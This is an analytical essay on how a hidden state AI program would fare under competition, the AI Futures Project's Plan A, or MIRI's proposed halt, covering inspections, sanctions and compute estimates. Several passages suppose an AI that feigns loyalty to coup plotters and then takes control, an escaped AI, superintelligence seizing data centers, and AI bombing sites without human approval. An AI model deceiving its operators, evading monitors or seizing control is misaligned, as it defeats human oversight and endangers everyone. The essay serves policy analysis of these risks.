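Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that independent teams examine models, their training data and their code, and that developers adopt security that even senior executives can't bypass. It advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A covert program could adopt the technical safeguards, but Forethought acknowledges that the program's leaders might be able to remove them. The program's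 audits would also be less independent, and it couldn't share its best models widely while keeping them secret.

A legislature might still have some oversight. American law lets the president restrict notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress. A similar arrangement could give a few people outside the executive branch a chance to object to an AI program, but they would have trouble judging a technical project without expert help. Rules for the rest of the government may be more reliable, because they can work even if nobody applying them knows about the program. If the army inspects every AI system it buys and requires several people to approve major orders, those rules will also apply to a system that came from a hidden data center.

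The people trying to seize power could also be wrong about whether the AI is loyal to them. An AI that only pretended to be loyal might help them overthrow the government and later take control from them. Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed for a while. A small, secretive group would have little outside help in discovering the deception before the AI took control.

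## Under which international arrangements would a hidden program matter most?

A hidden program with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips would be a minor competitor in today's AI race, but it could have the most advanced AI in the world if everyone else had stopped. Today the program would break no agreement on AI, because no binding one exists. If there were an agreement to slow or halt AI, discovering that a member had cheated might end the agreement.

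### Competition without binding limits

At the end of 2025, a hidden program with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips would have had about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. If the total keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year and the program can't get more chips, its share falls below 0.05% in two years. Its staff could read published papers, download open models and perhaps steal better ones, so their AI would keep improving. But they would have trouble overtaking an industry with thousands of times as much hardware.

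A program inside a leading AI company, or supplied by one, would be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American model kept secret for six months could therefore double the gap without China knowing. Scher and colleagues also thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them as they recognized what superintelligence would mean for their power.

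A government that discovered a rival's covert AI program would probably spy on it, restrict the rival's access to chips and speed up its own work. Two arrangements from September 2026 add some oversight and communication, but neither has a published method for looking for hidden programs.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits the companies to monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor check the monitoring, and a board committee reviews the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the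 accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The White House said it wanted the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027. The auditors will work for companies that volunteered, and will have no authority to search for a program run by a foreign state or by another part of the American government.

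Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Its charter proposes studying whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement could give American officials earlier warning of an accident at a known company, but they wouldn't learn from it what China was doing.

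On September 25 and 26, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention no inspections or limits. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

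Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two countries are still competing while they talk.

The incident channel could help when one government becomes suspicious. American officials could ask about an unexplained data center before acting on a false alarm, and either side could warn the other about an AI system that had escaped. But a government with a hidden program could lie or say nothing.

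### A slowdown in which open computing keeps growing

The AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips, and each moves its existing chips into data centers that the other country can audit. Companies continue to use these data centers to train and sell AI, below a shared capability limit that both countries raise at the same pace.

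According to Astral Codex Ten, the limit stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Researchers then use millions or billions of these systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AI, data centers on their territory, and a share of the wealth.

The world's total stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If it starts at roughly 200 million H100e, it reaches 20 billion and then 2 trillion. The share held by a hidden program that stays at 100,000 H100e would fall from 1/2,000 to 1/200,000 and then to 1/20,000,000.

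These ratios exaggerate how far behind the program would be, because Plan A holds the open systems back. A hidden program that caught up during the pause could keep going and build the most capable AI in the world, but it would still have far fewer copies. Other countries could use their billions of expert-level systems to search for the program, fix weaknesses in their computer networks and develop defenses.

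That would probably be enough against a program with slightly better AI. It might not be enough against a superintelligence, but the program would first have to build one. A member of the AI Futures Project says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that even a competent hidden program would have about 1/30 of the computing power that leading companies had before the agreement. The program's staff also couldn't easily use the open expert-level systems for forbidden research, because monitors would watch how people used them.

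### A halt

MIRI's draft agreement would stop the overt frontier of AI from advancing. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models, but the agreement would ban research that moves AI toward superintelligence.

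The limit on cluster size makes the limits on training enforceable. If an H100 runs at around 40% of its theoretical peak, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden program with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about seven hours. In 100 days, it could train a model with roughly 350 times as much computation as the agreement allowed anyone else to use.

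During a halt, the hidden program wouldn't have to catch up with models that kept improving. If its government had kept a copy of the best model from before the halt, any improvement on that model would put the program ahead of everyone. Without a copy, the program would probably still have enough chips to train a similar model.

However, a hidden program would gain much less new knowledge under this halt than under Plan A. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the threshold for monitoring. The restrictions would also keep a hidden program from using new methods that others would otherwise have published, so it would have to rely on what people knew before the halt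 and on its own discoveries.

The halt would have to cover more than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years, although it could take longer to get from there to superintelligence. They would start with a council of the two leading powers and persuade or pressure other countries to join.

Timing also matters, because the draft mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues say that if existing models could already do a large part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used them. That would require much more intrusive inspections. This may already be a problem, given how much AI companies now use their models for research.

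| | Today's competition | Plan A | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for open developers | No binding limits | A shared limit on capability, which rises until the mid-2030s | No training above 10²⁴ operations, no research toward superintelligence |
| Open computing power | Growing about 3.3-fold a year | Grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 | In monitored facilities, with much less reason to expand |
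| Position of a program with 100,000 H100e | Far behind, unless it has a leading company's help | Far behind in computing, with a small chance of passing the limit on capability before 2040 | Possibly the most advanced in the world |
| Knowledge that reaches it | Published research, open models, stolen secrets | Most new algorithms | Methods and models from before the halt |
| Likely response to discovery | Spying, export controls, faster development | Destruction of the cheater's declared chips, or a race | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or attack |

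### Protection against cheating or against collapse

The growth of open computing protects Plan A from small hidden programs, but it would also make the agreement's collapse more dangerous. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The agreement's rules keep countries from using these chips to start an intelligence explosion, but if the agreement failed, countries could quickly redirect them to that purpose.

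The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By 2033, when the stock of computing has grown 100-fold, an explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030, so progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

Those figures come from extending one rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase, so the shortest times are very uncertain. Some experiments and training runs might take weeks however many chips a project had. But Davidson's argument also applies to an intelligence explosion that takes longer than a day. If a shortage of computing would have prevented an explosion in 2030, Plan A could make one possible by removing the shortage.

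Banned algorithms would accumulate along with the chips. Under Plan A, companies have to publish their new algorithms, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could use all the banned algorithms at once.

The growing stock of computing also makes it easier to hide a program inside a declared data center. To rule out secret use of 500,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.25% of the world's computing if the total were 200 million H100e, and all but 0.000025% if it were 2 trillion. By the late 2030s, a few people who had found a way to deceive the monitors might have far more computing than any secret building could hold.

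A long halt largely avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips and allow monitored factories to make new ones, but their ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to build more. They admit that keeping the chips would let a country that openly abandoned the agreement start building superintelligence fairly quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

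One of Plan A's authors argues that dismantling the chip industry would make a hidden program more valuable. A project with 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage when other countries have billions, but it would have no serious competitor if the industry were gone and negotiators still couldn't agree on how to restart AI safely.

A participant in the discussion of Plan A pointed out that a very capable AI would have little to work with in a world without large data centers or advanced robots. Its owners would have to build factories, robots and weapons, which other countries would probably see and bomb. Under Plan A, the same AI might be able to take over existing data centers and robots. A halt therefore looks safer than Plan A against a hidden program meant to dominate other countries through industry, though a cyberattack would need much less construction.

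Davidson suggests a compromise in which governments stop building chips and data centers but let algorithms improve slowly. A hidden program would benefit if those algorithms leaked. To limit this, developers could favor methods that work only with very large amounts of computing power, or design their software for special chips that a hidden program wouldn't have.

Davidson isn't sure this would be safer than Plan A but would try it first, because governments could add computing later much more easily than they could get rid of trillions of dollars' worth of data centers. This reasoning is convincing as long as governments can prevent a sudden breakthrough in algorithms, which a hidden program would get before anyone could add more chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project accepts that a version based on limiting computing might be easier to enforce and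 says it deserves its own detailed scenario.

### Open research and resident auditors

Plan A relies heavily on what it calls total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR staff member, explains that anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including code, model designs and test results, and could run the same experiments. The trained models and customers' data would stay protected.

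If rival companies' experts could look through a known company's work, it would be much harder to hide a forbidden project there. The experts also wouldn't have to know in advance which questions to ask. By contrast, when METR studied the risks at several AI companies, it couldn't ask for something as basic as a detailed description of their training process. The companies decided what METR could publish, and for months only a few of its staff could discuss the answers.

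Openness does nothing to reveal a separate secret program, however, and gives that program free research. One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much progress would leak under three policies:

| Policy | Progress that hidden programs could use | Safety-related information that outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| All research is public | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish approved findings | 24% | 40% |
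| Isolated auditors say almost nothing | 7% | About 0% |

The percentages are personal guesses, but they imply that publishing everything would give hidden programs more than five times as much useful progress as near-total secrecy would. Without publication, though, almost nobody outside the laboratories could check whether the open systems were safe. The AI Futures Project accepts that publication would help hidden programs because it expects them to be short of chips and open algorithms to improve slowly. Under a halt, there would be much less new research to leak.

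Companies would also lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, so both would probably resist. The METR essay therefore predicts a more limited system based on outside auditors, some of whom would work inside the companies.

MIRI has suggested using on-site auditors to verify a halt in AI development. A company such as OpenAI would stop developing new models and sell only products based on existing ones, and the United States and China would each place a few auditors there to check that it complied. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

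Auditors can work under strict secrecy, though it may be uncomfortable. In METR's first test of this kind, one employee spent three weeks inside a company and couldn't discuss the work even with his manager. But an auditor inside a company would probably discover a hidden program elsewhere only if the company's researchers, chips or models began to disappear. An auditor from a rival country might also learn methods that the rival's own hidden program could use.

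### Sanctions and destruction

Under MIRI's draft, governments would first respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, they could disrupt the forbidden work by other means, up to destroying data centers. MIRI thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence could kill everyone would be willing to go that far.

The United States and China would be the hardest countries to punish for violating the agreement. They would lead the council that governs it, both have nuclear weapons, and sanctions on either would hurt the countries that imposed them. They are also the countries most capable of running a large hidden program.

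Plan A tries to make the chips easier to destroy by putting them in vulnerable places. American companies would build their new data centers in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy its own data centers as it withdrew, and its rival could attack any that remained. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular coded messages from the other side. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

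The threat covers only declared data centers, so it can't stop a hidden program directly. But a country caught running one would risk losing almost all its other AI. In the scenario's final year, that loss would be enormous compared with anything the hidden program had.

Forethought doubts that destroying a cheater's data center or triggering a coded shutdown would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion took a week, detecting it a few days late might be too late. The cheater could copy its new AI to another location before anyone destroyed the original data center. It could also use the AI to defend its sites, and it might already have disabled the coded shutdown.

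The other government also might not want to carry out the threat to destroy the violator's data centers. Suppose the United States breaks the agreement in 2040. If China destroys the American data centers, the United States will destroy China's. Both would have to fall back on chips they had kept in storage, which are divided between them in the same proportion as before the agreement. China would go from more than half as much computing power as the United States to only a tenth as much. It might prefer to keep its data centers and race the United States to develop AI.

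In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack. Here the same fear would discourage a government from destroying a cheater's data centers, even though the agreement depends on its willingness to do so. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could rebuild. By 2040 that could mean destroying most of the economy. A president or Chinese leader who hadn't negotiated the agreement and didn't share the negotiators' fear of AI might well refuse.

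Davidson's possible solution is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. It would also conflict with the agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

The plan becomes more complicated when a third power has enough computing power for an intelligence explosion. If some of Europe's data centers were near the United States and others were near China, neither country could destroy all of them by itself. Each would have to trust the other to destroy the rest.

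### Estimating what a cheater could do

During a long halt, governments would gradually lose track of what a hidden program might be able to build. One response would be an international "shadow" project with about as many chips as inspectors thought a cheater could have. Its staff would work under close supervision and report their progress. If the project found a way to train dangerous AI on 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, governments would know to search for smaller data centers.

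The shadow project might itself create the dangerous AI, or produce methods that a real cheater could steal. It could also give false reassurance. If the shadow project and a real hidden program each had an independent 20% chance of finding an important new algorithm in a decade, there would be a 16% chance that only the hidden program found one.

MIRI hasn't taken a firm position on imitating a hidden program, but a limited version seems more useful than a full imitation. For example, a team could measure how much existing models improve when they run on more chips, without trying to invent new training methods. Governments would remain uncertain about what the hidden program had discovered, but the work would be much less dangerous than a full imitation.

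### How inspections can threaten the country they inspect

Each of these arrangements requires countries to reveal something, and a rival might use what it learned to attack them. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that a rival could defeat that country more easily. For some weapons, there may be no level of inspection that does both.

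Weapons inspections can expose a country to spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's leaders had reason to fear that United Nations inspectors were helping the United States find targets. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, avoided some of this problem by relying on satellites, since the Soviet Union wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. Although satellites can count missile silos, they can't show what the chips in a data center are doing.

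An inspector who visits a data center learns where its power and cooling equipment is, who works there and how the guards operate. If the military uses the data center, the inspector may also learn what kind of AI the military has. Governments would therefore want to exempt their military sites from inspection. But an exempt site would be an obvious place to put a forbidden program.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking only what the agreement limits. They might confirm that a military data center had a certain number of chips and was running existing models instead of training new ones, without seeing what the models were doing. Scher and colleagues want chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that could report this. Until those exist, they expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access, which a military would be much less likely to allow.

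Under Plan A, the vulnerability is meant to serve as a safeguard. A country that puts its data centers next to its rival can't protect them, so it has more reason to comply. Countries might accept this for commercial AI, but the Pentagon seems much less likely to move the computers that control its weapons to Mongolia, on China's border.

A halt makes part of the inspection easier, because inspectors can ignore most details of a data center that has stopped training models. But a single hidden program could gain more under a halt, so each side would want stronger proof that its rival had none. That would require access to undeclared buildings, including secret military ones, which may make a halt harder to verify than an arrangement that allows training to continue.

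### Which is more likely, cheating or collapse?

The AI Futures Project worries more about the end of an agreement than about a hidden program. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement will dissolve or become much weaker by 2040, and a 10% chance that a hidden program will secretly reach the level of top human experts. In another estimate, one author gives a 20% chance that a hidden program will overtake the open developers or come close enough to force them to respond.

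The same author thinks a hidden program's success would be about 1.3 times as bad as a collapse. Multiplying the 20% by 1.3 gives 26%, still only about half the figure for collapse. These are rough judgments from people who designed the plan, and a "much weaker" agreement might still be useful. But it is plausible that collapse is the bigger concern, because an agreement can end in many ways without successful cheating.

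Astral Codex Ten cites the treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. They lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. Neither arrangement broke down because of a secret weapons program.

Plan A might be especially vulnerable to disputes because it leaves so many decisions for later. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. Governments could see almost all AI research but would have to negotiate each time they disagreed about what to ban. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had deliberately left this open, and that handling disputes case by case would still be much better than the current situation.

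Cheating and collapse can also make each other more likely. Discovery of a hidden program could end an agreement, and so might a false accusation. Some of the 50% chance of collapse therefore comes from hidden programs, whether real or falsely alleged. A government that expects the agreement to fail within a few years, in turn, has a strong reason to prepare a hidden program now, so that it will be ahead when the race restarts.

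If an agreement has a 50% chance of lasting ten years and its yearly risk of collapse stays the same, it has only a 12.5% chance of lasting thirty. One of Plan A's authors considers a complete shutdown worse than Plan A because a shutdown might need to last for decades. The risk might fall, though, as inspectors gained experience and countries got used to the rules. And if a shutdown did collapse, the countries that resumed racing would have far fewer chips.
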